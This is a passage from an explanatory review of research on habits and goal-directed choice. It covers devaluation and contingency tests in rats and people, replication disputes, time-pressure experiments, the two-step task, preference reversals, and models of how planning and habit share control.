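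Collins's simulations suggest why researchers could have mistaken this process for reward learning. In a simple choice between two options, the habit process performed at chance on its own. When working memory controlled about half of the decision, it led to the better option often enough for the habit process to favour that option too and choose much as a model-free learner would. It is therefore hard to tell the two apart in experiments with only one possible mistake. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* gives some independent support for the working-memory half of the model. In a task with four options, the latest reward seemed to replace people's estimate for the option they had chosen, whereas a cached value would have moved only part of the way towards that reward. But their estimates for the other options did change gradually.

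Collins does not claim to have ruled out model-free learning. A model with all three processes fitted less well but could also reproduce the pattern of mistakes. In some related experiments, participants took a later test without feedback, when working memory could no longer help, and the results fit the standard account. "Habit" is also a somewhat loose term here, since participants saw each image only 10 to 15 times and there was no devaluation test. The study supports a rule by which repetition strengthens responses, but it doesn't show that this rule produces the inflexible behaviour of an overtrained rat.

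### How to tell a stored value from a tendency to repeat

The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) describes a practical difference between the accounts: if habits depend on value, relearning what an outcome is worth should be enough to change them. An experimenter could test this by continuing to give an overtrained rat the spoiled food. Repeated bad outcomes should weaken a cached value within a few presses, whereas a value-free habit should grow stronger with every press.

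A healthy rat would probably stop pressing on either account, because its goal-directed system would also learn that the lever now brings bad food. The experimenter would first need to disable that system, perhaps by damaging the dorsomedial striatum. Even then, a Pavlovian tendency to withdraw from the lever could be mistaken for a fall in cached value. The result from the mice that kept pressing when pressing delayed their drink is also inconclusive. Most of their presses had gone unrewarded during training as well, so a cached value might have fallen too slowly to stop them within an hour.

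It may be easier to vary repetition and reward separately. Suppose that a rat has only one lever available at a time and that α is 0.01. It presses the left lever 200 times and gets food on a quarter of the presses, and it presses the right lever 50 times and gets food every time. The expected values and habit strengths are then:

| | Left lever: 200 presses, 50 rewards | Right lever: 50 presses, 50 rewards |
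|---|---|---|
| Cached value, Q | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Value-free habit, H | 0.87 | 0.39 |

The experimenter could then devalue the food, leaving a planner no reason to press either lever, and offer both levers without delivering anything. A rat relying on cached values should prefer the right lever, and a rat relying on repetition should prefer the left. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports evidence for the second pattern in people, from models in which habit strength depended only on how often a person had performed a sequence of actions. If an animal stores both cached values and repetition, its preference would depend on the weight of each. To estimate the two weights, the experimenter would have to vary the number of presses and the number of rewards over a wide range.

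## The search for habits in people

Overtrained rats and mice often keep working for food they no longer want. Researchers have tried to produce the same effect in people, and most published attempts have failed. The failures are hard to interpret because people may need more practice than rats to form a habit, or may form habits and then overrule them. Participants who kept responding may also still have had good reasons to.

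### Pressing for chocolate and corn chips

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the rat experiment for 32 healthy adults, who fasted for at least six hours and then lay in a brain scanner. When one abstract image was on the screen, pressing one button could earn M&Ms. A second image and button went with Fritos, and a third image signalled a rest. Participants pressed as often as they liked. Each second there was a one-in-ten chance that a reward would become available, and the next press collected it. This is an interval schedule, the kind that produces habits fastest in rats. One group trained for two eight-minute sessions on a single day, and the other for twelve sessions over three days.

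Participants then ate one of the foods until they no longer found it pleasant, and returned to the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for that food. The three-day group kept pressing for both foods, although their ratings of the devalued food had fallen about as much as the one-day group's. In the three-day group, the posterior putamen also responded more strongly to the images as training went on. This region is part of the striatum and probably corresponds to the rat's dorsolateral striatum. These scans were taken during training, not the test, so they don't show that this activity made people keep pressing.

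### Attempts to repeat the result

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five experiments, and in none of them did extra training make people less sensitive to devaluation. In one, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. A second experiment used loud noise instead of shocks. In a third, 43 people practised some responses for one day and others for three, and then learned which outcomes had lost their value.

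The last two experiments repeated the procedure with snacks, in New York and Amsterdam, without a scanner. During training in New York, people in the one-day group averaged about 1,900 presses and people in the three-day group about 8,600. At the test, both groups pressed less than before for the devalued food and more for the other one. The two changes differed by 0.66 presses a second in the one-day group and 0.84 in the three-day group, so the overtrained people were, if anything, slightly more sensitive to the devaluation. The data favoured a model without an effect of training by a factor of about four, which is moderate evidence against such an effect.

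The New York experiment was not an exact copy. Participants heard at the start of every day that they need not press for food they didn't want, whereas Tricomi's participants received their instructions only on the first day. The reminders might have kept people thinking about the outcome.

Two later studies make small differences in procedure a less likely explanation. Eva Pool and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment at several laboratories and preregistered their main analyses. Rani Gera and colleagues (2023), including Tricomi and O'Doherty, repeated it with participants in a scanner. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) report in *The evaluation of devaluation* that the one-day and three-day groups reduced their pressing by similar amounts in both studies.

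### Habits in a day, or food that people still wanted

When Pool and Gera grouped participants by how much each had adjusted to the devaluation, they found that most people in both training groups had barely adjusted. A minority who adjusted a lot had produced the average drop. Both teams proposed that the task does produce habits, but that a single day is enough to form one, so two more days add little.

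Vázquez-Millán and colleagues find this implausible. Even if one day produces a habit, it should be weaker than a three-day habit, and a good test should detect the difference. People who formed rigid habits so quickly would also get stuck with bad ones whenever their circumstances changed.

They suspect instead that many of the people who kept pressing still wanted the food. Participants know they don't have to eat what they earn while they are full. They may want the snacks for later, think that the point of the experiment is to get a high score, or press because they are bored. Some may have stopped eating early out of embarrassment or to finish sooner. Pleasantness ratings of the food fell on average, but they may not have fallen for everyone, and Pool and Gera were making claims about individuals.

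To avoid these problems, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. Their 107 students earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which at first were worth the same amount. After one or three days of training, a message announced a crisis in which one of the two would now cost them money. The amount of training again made no significant difference. The researchers then scored each person with an index that Pool's group had used:

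adaptation = (change in pressing for the valued outcome) − (change in pressing for the devalued outcome)

Someone who keeps pressing twice a second for diamonds but stops pressing for gold scores 0 − (−2) = 2. If pressing doesn't change for either outcome, the score is 0, as one would expect from a habit.

The researchers had predicted a single group of flexible people, but they found two groups. The more flexible group had 71 members, and most of the other 36 people had also adjusted to some extent. The more flexible group included 77% of the people trained for three days and 56% of those trained for one. If longer training had produced habits, the first percentage should have been lower than the second.

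In this experiment, participants who found the devalued outcome less unpleasant, relative to the other one, adjusted less (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed Pool's and Gera's earlier data and found similar correlations between loss of pleasantness and adjustment, 0.20 and 0.28 respectively. Incomplete devaluation therefore probably explains some of the persistence, but the largest correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in adjustment between people. Ratings are a rough measure, so the true relation may be stronger, but these figures don't show that most of the persistent participants still wanted the food.

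The switch to money does not settle the question either, because no comparison group ate snacks under otherwise identical conditions. Losing money may also give people a stronger reason to overrule a habit than a full stomach does, so fewer people might keep responding in the money version even if both versions produced habits.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the adaptation index also has a flaw. It classed some people as insensitive to devaluation even though they never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test. These people had pressed so rarely in training that stopping hardly changed their score. The proposal that habits form in a day would be more convincing if people trained for only a few minutes adjusted to devaluation clearly more than people trained for a full day.

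The same difficulty arises in research on compulsive behaviour, where persistence after devaluation is often used to measure habit. In *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 443 adults who had learned to press keys to prevent a scream or a scraping noise. The researchers then turned one sound down to 15% of its volume and counted further responses to its cue as habitual avoidance. But a person might reasonably prefer silence to a quiet scream, so these responses could have been deliberate. De Wit and colleagues suggest that when people with compulsive disorders do badly on devaluation tests, the cause may be weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

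### When pressing stops paying

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used the other standard test for habits, contingency degradation, in three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students, who pressed keys to earn coins. The strength of the link between pressing and coins is

ΔP = P(coins | press) − P(coins | no press)

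During training, pressing earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing never did, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, was 0.6. In the test, pressing still earned coins 60% of the time, but not pressing earned them 90% of the time. ΔP was now −0.3, so people could earn more coins by not pressing.

In the first experiment, each student practised with one image for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. When pressing was no longer rewarded, it fell from 90% of opportunities to 38% for the overtrained image, and from 88% to 36% for the other. When the researchers looked only at each student's first test, they saw a hint that extra training had made people less flexible. They planned the third experiment around that comparison, with almost three times as many students, and no longer saw the effect.

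Some students kept pressing, but they tended to believe, wrongly, that it still helped. An action that depends on a false belief about its outcome is still goal-directed, since correcting the belief should change the action. Molinero and colleagues raise a related objection to a study by Matilde Vaghi and colleagues, in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed more than healthy people after the link had weakened. The difference appeared mainly when pressing still helped a little, and in that case continuing to press is the best policy if pressing has no downside.

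### Responding before there is time to reconsider

In most of these tests, people could take their time. An overtrained person might feel drawn to the button but hold back because she remembers that she no longer wants the snack, and the test would then miss her habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think this could explain why the self-paced tests have found no effect of training.

Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) developed a method that limits how long people have to prepare a response. Participants first learned which response went with each of four stimuli. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli, which is called *remapping*. In the test, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to respond on the fourth. The experimenters controlled preparation time by varying how long before the fourth tone the stimulus appeared.

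When people had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, they often gave the old response to a stimulus that now required a different one. They made more of these errors after several days of training than after a single session, but the difference disappeared when they had longer to prepare. The stimulus apparently triggers the practised response before a person has worked out the new one.

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a similar effect in people who had to switch between two sets of learned responses. When they responded within about half a second to a second, those with more training were more biased towards the set they had practised most. The bias had largely disappeared by two and a half to three seconds. If overtraining had simply made people tired or less able to control themselves, the bias should have lasted longer.

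These experiments are good evidence that practice creates a tendency to respond to a situation in a certain way. They do not show that the tendency is insensitive to the outcome's worth, because remapping changes how to get the reward but not how much it is worth. The old response has also been repeated and rewarded, so its intrusions could come from a cached value or from repetition alone.

David Luque and colleagues came closer to answering the original question by combining time pressure with devaluation. As Molinero and colleagues describe the results, people still chose correctly after three days of training, but when they had to respond within half a second, switching away from a practised response slowed them down more after extra training. This slowdown disappeared when they had four seconds to respond.

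This slowing and the remapping errors may not reflect the same thing. Pablo Martínez-López and colleagues measured both in the same people and found no correlation between the two.

### Devaluation under time pressure

Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same training and then tested one with remapping and the other with devaluation. Participants played a character called Sam, who volunteered for four organisations, each shown as a coloured building. They learned whether Sam should phone each one or cycle there. A correct response earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape. Everyone completed 1,440 training trials over six sessions. In the test, they had to respond on the third of three tones, between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds after the building appeared.

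For the 28 people in the remapping group, two organisations had changed how they wanted Sam to contact them. With less than half a second to prepare, people answered correctly about 64% of the time for the changed buildings and 89% of the time for the unchanged ones. Old responses to the changed buildings became much less common as preparation time increased. Because there were only two possible responses, even a random error on a changed building looked like an old habit. But people made errors on only 11% of trials with unchanged buildings, which suggests that random errors explain a minority of the old responses.

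The 29 people in the devaluation group learned that Sam was now bored with either faces or landscapes, and they had to stop responding to the two organisations that led to the devalued outcome. They responded to these organisations slightly more often when they had more time. If habits are fast and control is slow, they should have done so most often when they were rushed. Two participants who did the opposite of what they were told produced much of the increase. Without them, it was statistically clear in only one of the three longer time windows.

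One complication is that rushed people responded less to everything. They failed to respond on about 22% of the shortest trials even when the outcome was still valuable, and this could have hidden some habitual responses. Rafei and colleagues therefore calculated a corrected index:

habit index = 1 − [P(press | valued) − P(press | devalued)]

The index is 0 for someone who always responds for the valued outcome and never for the devalued one, and 1 for someone who responds equally often for both. On average, it fell from 0.38 at the shortest preparation times to about 0.32 at the longest, while a comparable index for remapping fell from 0.50 to about 0.10. The corrected devaluation results therefore change in the predicted direction, but only slightly.

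An index of 0.32 is still well above 0, and fast habits are a poor explanation for errors that people make when they have plenty of time. Some participants may not have known which outcome each building led to. Participants' accuracy on a test of this knowledge fell from 93% to 79% during training, and with the two people who went against the instructions excluded, those who knew less had a higher index. Everyone had to correct their mistakes before the main test, but this may not have been enough. The researchers also did not check whether participants had stopped valuing the outcome Sam was bored with. Because nobody received only brief training, the experiment can't show whether practice caused the slips in either group.

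Du and Haith (2025) argue that remapping produces clearer results because choosing which response to make becomes habitual more readily than deciding whether to respond at all. Most human devaluation tests only require people to hold back, so they may be testing the decision that is slower to become a habit. But the standard test with rats also measures whether the animal holds back, so this doesn't explain why rats and people seem to differ. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, since Rafei and colleagues note that the effect has been hard to replicate in rodents too.

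### Habits in everyday life

A few days of practice in a laboratory is very little compared with years of making coffee in the same kitchen. The psychologist Wendy Wood and her colleagues have studied actions that people already repeat in daily life. In diary studies published in 2002, students recorded about once an hour what they were doing and thinking. They performed between a third and a half of the recorded actions almost every day and usually in the same place, often while thinking about something else.

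These studies identify habits by repetition in a stable setting, so many of the actions they count could still be goal-directed, like the skilled typist's keystrokes.

Studies of people whose surroundings change give better evidence that a situation triggers the action. In 2005, Wood and colleagues reported that when students moved to a new university, habits such as exercising and watching television tended to survive if the new setting was similar to the old one, and to break down if it was different. This fits the idea that familiar surroundings prompt the behaviour. But moving also changes the advantages and drawbacks of an activity. A student may exercise less because the gym is now further away, which would be a goal-directed change.

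An experiment from Wood's group in 2011 was closer to a devaluation test. People at a cinema received fresh or week-old popcorn. Among those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema, people given stale popcorn ate about as much as people given fresh, although they disliked it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less when the popcorn was stale. The experiment did not assign people to different amounts of practice, so regular popcorn eaters may have differed from the others in more than habit. Still, it is better evidence than the diaries that an everyday action can persist when its outcome is bad.

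Questionnaires measure how automatic an action feels to people. *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* (Foerde, 2025) reviews studies in which patients described restricting their food as habitual, and those who had been ill longer described it as more strongly habitual. Yet most of the devaluation experiments it reviews found no significant difference between patients and healthy people. In a study that sampled daily life, patients reported more habits than healthy people did, but did not rate them as stronger. How often people repeat an action, how automatic it feels and whether it survives devaluation are therefore related, but measuring one can't replace measuring the others.

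Everyday learning might still provide the amount of practice that laboratory training lacks. Du and Haith tested how well people could withhold responses based on associations they already knew from outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. They found that extensive practice affected withholding for these responses, an effect they had not found with newly learned ones.

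## Deliberate, goal-directed choice

In most human experiments on habits, people cut back on an action once they no longer wanted what it earned. Model-based evaluation is the standard account of how a person or a rat combines knowledge of an action's outcome with the outcome's current value.

### Working backwards from the outcomes

The formula in the first section, which weights the worth of each outcome by its probability, covers actions that lead straight to an outcome. Many actions lead to a further choice instead. The value of such an action is

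Q(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

where P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s, and V(s) is the value of the best option available there. If that option leads to yet another choice, the same formula gives its value too, so the planner can start from the final outcomes and work back to the present.

Suppose a hungry hiker reaches a fork. The left path comes out at a bakery 70% of the time and at a spring 30% of the time, and the right path does the reverse. At the bakery she could have bread, worth 8 to her, or cake, worth 5. At the spring she could drink, worth 4, or rest, worth 2. If she ignores the delay, the bakery is worth 8 and the spring 4, so

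Q(left) = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8

Q(right) = 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2

She then eats a large sandwich she finds in her bag, after which bread and cake are worth only 1 to her. Q(left) drops to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 and Q(right) to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1, so she should now go right. A hiker who relied on the cached values of 6.8 and 5.2 would still go left.

Rats sometimes look as if they are comparing routes in this way. Dolan and Dayan describe how rats hesitate at a fork in a maze and look back and forth, a behavior psychologists call *vicarious trial and error*. Rats that do this more learn better, and rats do it less as they get to know the maze. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. While a rat stands still at a fork, the cells for places further along a path can fire in sequence. Damage to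 the hippocampus stops rats from looking back and forth. But O'Doherty and colleagues note that goal-directed choice in simple lever tasks does not always seem to need the hippocampus, so these sequences may be specific to planning routes.

### Learning a maze before it holds food

Tolman's case for mental maps relied on *latent learning*, which takes place without a reward and shows in behaviour only once the animal has a reason to use it. In 1930 he and C. H. Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on. By the twelfth day, the third group made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food all along.

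A purely model-free learner should improve more slowly. Under the step-by-step rule from the first section, the first meal raises only the value of the final turn, the second also raises the value of the turn before it, and the value of the first turn doesn't rise until the fourteenth meal. A learner that raised the value of every turn in a successful run at once would be faster, but it would also raise the value of any wrong turns. The maze result is not quite conclusive, because the experimenters took the rats out when they reached the end, and getting out may have been a small reward.

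Dolan and Dayan describe a cleaner test in people, by Jan Gläscher and colleagues. Participants first learned where each choice tended to lead, without earning any rewards, so they had no useful cached values. The experimenters then told them what the end points were worth, and the participants' first choices were already sensible. Their reliance on the model declined quickly over the following trials, though nothing had contradicted it.

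### Tasting a food in a new state

The hiker took her full stomach into account immediately when planning, but Balleine and Dickinson found that rats often do not adjust to such changes right away. In experiments from around 1990, well-fed rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then made the rats hungry and counted their presses when the lever no longer delivered food. The hungry rats pressed no more than well-fed ones unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing at their old rate unless they had eaten the food when full.

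Animals learn what an outcome is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state, which Balleine and Dickinson call *incentive learning*. Suppose a rat has eaten a food only when full and learned that it was worth 2. Hunger would now make the food worth 10, but the rat has never eaten it while hungry, so it still values pressing the lever for it at 2. If the rat then eats some of the food while hungry, away from the lever, the value of pressing rises towards 10 without another press, which could not happen if that value were cached.

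Illness works similarly. After a single pairing of food with nausea, rats kept pressing for the food until they had tasted it again, apparently because they had to discover that it now disgusted them. The usual devaluation tests already include this tasting, so they don't show that it is needed. An animal that eats its fill of a food tastes it while full, and an animal that becomes ill after each of several meals of the same food tastes it again at every meal after the first.

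The salt lever described earlier attracted rats before they had tasted strong salt in their new state, so Pavlovian responses seem to need no such experience. An older salt experiment is harder to reconcile with incentive learning. As Dolan and Dayan describe it, thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had earned salt pressed more than the others, even though the lever now delivered nothing. But Dickinson reported in 1986 that the effect did not depend on which action had earned the salt, so the extra pressing may have been a Pavlovian response to a place where the rats had encountered salt.

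If Balleine and Dickinson are right, even planned action depends on values the animal has learned through experience. The animal can plan a new route to an outcome it has valued before, but it may not notice that the outcome's value has changed. People may make the same mistake. For example, someone could carefully plan a holiday around a sport she loved at twenty and find out only when she plays it again that she no longer enjoys it. People can also learn from what others tell them, so they probably depend less than rats do on direct experience, such as tasting a food.

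### The two-step task

A devaluation test usually examines behaviour on a single occasion. Daw, Gershman and colleagues devised what researchers now call the *two-step task* to measure model-based and model-free learning continuously in the same person. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), 17 adults each completed 201 trials.

On each trial, the participant first chose between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to, say, the pink pair of options on 70% of trials and the blue pair on 30%. Symbol B had the reverse odds. The participant then chose one option from the pair and either won money or didn't. The four options' chances of paying out drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning. They knew that each symbol led mainly to one pair, but they had to find out which.

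The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant chooses A, arrives at the blue pair and wins. A simple model-free learner credits A, because choosing A ended in a reward, and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner concludes that the blue pair has become more valuable, and B is the better way to get there. If the win raises the value of the blue pair by 0.1, the formula adds 0.07 to B and only 0.03 to A. The two kinds of learner therefore tend to make these first choices on the next trial:

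| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Participants showed a mixture. They repeated their first choice more often after a win, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues described the mixture with a weight w:

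Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The median w was 0.39, so on this measure model-free values had somewhat more influence than planning. People differed a good deal, and half had a w between 0.29 and 0.59. *Arbitration between model-free and model-based control is not affected by transient changes* found the same mixture in a larger sample.

A low w need not mean that someone plans badly. In simulations, *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found that planning does not improve performance on the original task, so participants may have had little reason to make the effort. Daw and colleagues also scanned their participants' brains, expecting activity in the ventral striatum to track only model-free prediction errors, but it reflected a mixture too. A later reanalysis attributed this to flaws in the method and found no model-free prediction errors there, so the scans do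 not settle how much people rely on cached values.

### Planning with the wrong model

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argued that people can appear to use model-free learning because they have misunderstood the task. In the essay *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall that the idea came from a failed experiment on habits. Winning had affected participants' choices in a way that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They decided that the participants must be confused, and replaced the abstract instructions with a story. In one version, a magic carpet flew players to one of two mountains, and the story explained why it sometimes went to the wrong one. Almost all signs of model-free learning disappeared when participants were given a story.

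A poster with the same title, by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), reports a median weight (w) of 0.76 for the carpet story and 0.79 for a similar story about spaceships. The median was 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 in a repeat of it with 206 people. Only 45 people in total heard the stories.

The poster also reports simulations of agents that plan but have mistaken beliefs. One agent has a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones, as a person might if she thought rare transitions were flukes. Suppose it values both pairs at 0.5 and chooses A. A win after a common transition raises the value of the pink pair by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which improves A relative to B by (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.4 = 0.16. A win after a rare transition raises the value of the blue pair by only 0.1, which worsens A relative to B by 0.04. These effects would cancel out if the learning rates were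 equal, but here winning improves A relative to B by 0.06, averaged over the two kinds of transition. The standard analysis would count this as model-free learning, although the agent never stores a value for A or B.

The spaceship story provided a further test because different opening displays could mean the same thing, and a cached value for one display should not affect choices at another. The small remaining effect of winning was about equally strong whether or not the display had changed, so it probably came from a mistaken model. Researchers can also make the opposite error, as Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*. In some versions of the task, a purely model-free agent produces the pattern that is supposed to reveal planning.

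### What people do without a model

The result with the stories has not always replicated. When researchers in Madrid gave the magic-carpet instructions to 59 students, they found the familiar mixture again, even after excluding everyone who had failed a question about the rules.

In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) instead explained almost nothing to their participants. The 67 healthy volunteers had to discover for themselves what led to what in a simplified version of the task. In the first 300 trials, they repeated choices that had been rewarded. After 900 trials, only 10 of the 67 showed clear signs of planning. Planning increased sharply once the researchers explained the rules.

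The volunteers evidently had some knowledge of which transitions were common before they used it to choose. Even in the first 300 trials, they pressed the second key faster after a common transition (about 400 milliseconds) than after a rare one (about 515). The researchers also tried three planning models with mistaken beliefs, and all of them fitted the choices worse than the standard models did. This is evidence against confusion as a complete explanation, although people could be confused in many other ways.

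In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) looked for cached values in people who understood the rules. Participants chose which of two coloured leaves to sell to a wizard, who cared only about colour. The wind decided which side each leaf landed on. Everyone had to pass a quiz on this before starting. When two new colours appeared, participants who heard the story chose the same side as before on 47% of trials after a win and 44% after no win. This difference did not fade over three days of practice. Ben-Artzi and colleagues found a similar effect in earlier data from 50 people who had done the two-step task with a story.

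These participants knew that the side was irrelevant, so a mistaken model is a poor explanation. But the effect is only three percentage points and concerns the side of the screen, whereas Hare and Feher da Silva's argument is about the choice between the two symbols. Both groups could be right. People who understand a task may mostly plan, with a slight automatic tendency to choose whatever was last rewarded, while people who have to work out the rules alone may mostly repeat what succeeded.

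Researchers still rely on the distinction and the task. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) asked whether people can learn when to use each kind of control. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) used a version of the task with spaceships and aliens to measure model-based control. The dispute affects how to read such measures, since a low score might mean that a person misunderstood the instructions. It is also doubtful that the model-free score measures habit. Claire Gillan and colleagues found in 2015 that people with higher model-based scores were more sensitive to devaluation, but the model-free score did not predict who would keep responding for the devalued outcome.

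### Three meanings of "deliberate preference"

In the two-step task, planning means choosing by foreseen outcomes. When people call a preference "deliberate", they often also mean that the person thought slowly and hard, and that she approves of what she wants. The dieter who resolved to eat salad probably did all three, but the three don't always occur together.

A smoker who has run out of cigarettes finds her usual shop closed and immediately crosses the road to a petrol station. Her action depends on the outcome she expects, because she would not cross if she knew the station had no cigarettes. But she hardly thinks about it, and she wishes she didn't smoke. Model-based evaluation can apparently be quick, and perhaps even automatic.

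Slow, effortful thought doesn't have to be about outcomes. A clerk who thinks a rule is silly might still spend an hour working out which of two forms it requires, without considering what either form will achieve.

A person can also endorse something she does out of habit. For example, a driver fastens her seat belt without thinking every time she gets into the car, even to move it two metres up the drive, where the belt has no benefit. If asked, she would say she is glad to have the habit.

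Experiments on goal-directed action mainly test whether a subject chooses an action because of the outcome it expects, which is why rats can pass them. Experiments that impose time pressure provide some evidence about slow thought. Neither kind of experiment shows whether a person endorses a preference, and philosophers disagree about what endorsement requires.

### Preferences that depend on the question

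Asking people directly may seem the obvious way to find out what they prefer on reflection. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that the answer can depend on how one asks. They used pairs of bets such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | Lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | Lose $2 | $3.94 |

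From each pair of bets, one safe and one a long shot, participants chose the one they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern psychologists call a *preference reversal*. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

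If people simply reported a settled ranking of the bets, both questions should have produced the same order. Careless answers would produce about as many reversals in each direction, but the opposite reversal was much rarer. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that the question changes what people attend to. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win, $16 or $4, and adjusts it too little for the odds. When she chooses between the two bets, the odds matter more. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later ran experiments that supported this explanation, and found that most reversals arose because people overpriced the long shot.

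Such inconsistency can cost money. Suppose a woman values the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $4 but would rather play the safe bet. A trader could sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for $4. She would be a dollar poorer and own neither bet, and the trader could repeat the trades.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that participants were careless because little was at stake, or that they named high prices as an opening move in bargaining. In 1979 they paid people according to their answers and used a procedure in which exaggerating a price could only hurt the seller, but the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic had also found them among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. However, when experimenters in a 1990 study repeatedly exploited people's inconsistent answers, as the trader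 does, most people soon stopped giving them.

These results suggest that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. Some preferences stay the same however the question is asked. Almost everyone, for example, would rather win $16 than $4 at the same odds. A small change in emphasis can reverse the order of the two bets because they are nearly equal in average value. A choice between a good meal and a spoiled one would be much harder to reverse.

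Reflection doesn't always settle which of two inconsistent answers shows a person's real preference. When Lichtenstein and Slovic pointed out the inconsistency to some of their participants, several changed an answer, but others stood by both.

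## How the systems share control of behaviour

When planning favours one action and habit another, a process that theorists call *arbitration* determines which one the person performs. Most theories treat planning and habit as competing for control, but the two may also work together. Economists have built their own models of a divided agent, mainly to explain why people pay to restrict their own options.

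### Trusting the more certain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain uses whichever system has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. In their model, each system keeps a range of plausible values for every action, and the system with the narrower range controls behaviour, even if its estimate is lower. An animal that knows a lever pays out exactly half the time faces risk, but it is not uncertain about the lever's value.

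Both systems start without knowledge of the task, but the planner learns more from each experience. When a rat first presses a lever, enters the food tray and finds a pellet, a planner can work out at once that pressing is worthwhile, whereas a model-free learner needs more trials before value spreads back from the tray to the lever. The planner is therefore more certain early in training, and the rat responds to devaluation.

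Cached values become more certain with practice, but planning has a source of error that practice doesn't remove. The brain has to take shortcuts when it searches through several steps, so Daw and colleagues add some error for each step of the search, but none for looking up a cached value. After enough training, the cached value of pressing the lever becomes the more certain estimate, and the rat keeps pressing even when the reward has been devalued.

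The model also predicts two exceptions. Entering the tray is only one step from the food, so the planner is more accurate there and should keep control of that action even after long training. The planner should also keep control if the rat can press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The rat then has less experience of each action, and the model assumes that old evidence goes out of date, so the cached values never become certain enough to take over. Rats have shown both exceptions, although there is little evidence for the first.

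Daw and colleagues also reinterpret incentive learning. On their account, tasting a food in a new state mostly confirms the planning system's existing estimate of its value, making that estimate certain enough to override the cached value. Rats with a disabled habit system should then adjust their pressing without tasting the food in the new state, whereas on Balleine and Dickinson's account they would still need to taste it.

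### When planning is worth the delay

In this model the planner runs all the time, whichever system wins, so practice should not make decisions any faster. Yet rats at a fork in a maze look back and forth less as they get to know it. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed that the brain plans only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the delay:

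plan if VPI > R × τ

VPI, the *value of perfect information*, is how much better the animal expects to do if it learns an action's exact value before choosing. R is the average reward it earns per second, and τ (tau) is the number of seconds that planning takes.

Suppose a rat's cached value for pressing a lever is 5, with no uncertainty. Its cached value for pulling a chain is 4, but the true value is equally likely to be 1 or 7. Without planning, the rat would press the lever. If it planned and found that the chain was worth 7, it would switch and gain 2. If it found that the chain was worth 1, it would press the lever anyway and gain nothing. The value of perfect information (VPI) is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1. If planning takes 2 seconds and the rat earns 0.2 per second, it gives up 0.4 in reward by planning. This is less than the VPI, so the rat should plan. If rewards came three times as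 fast, it would give up 1.2 and should act on its cached values.

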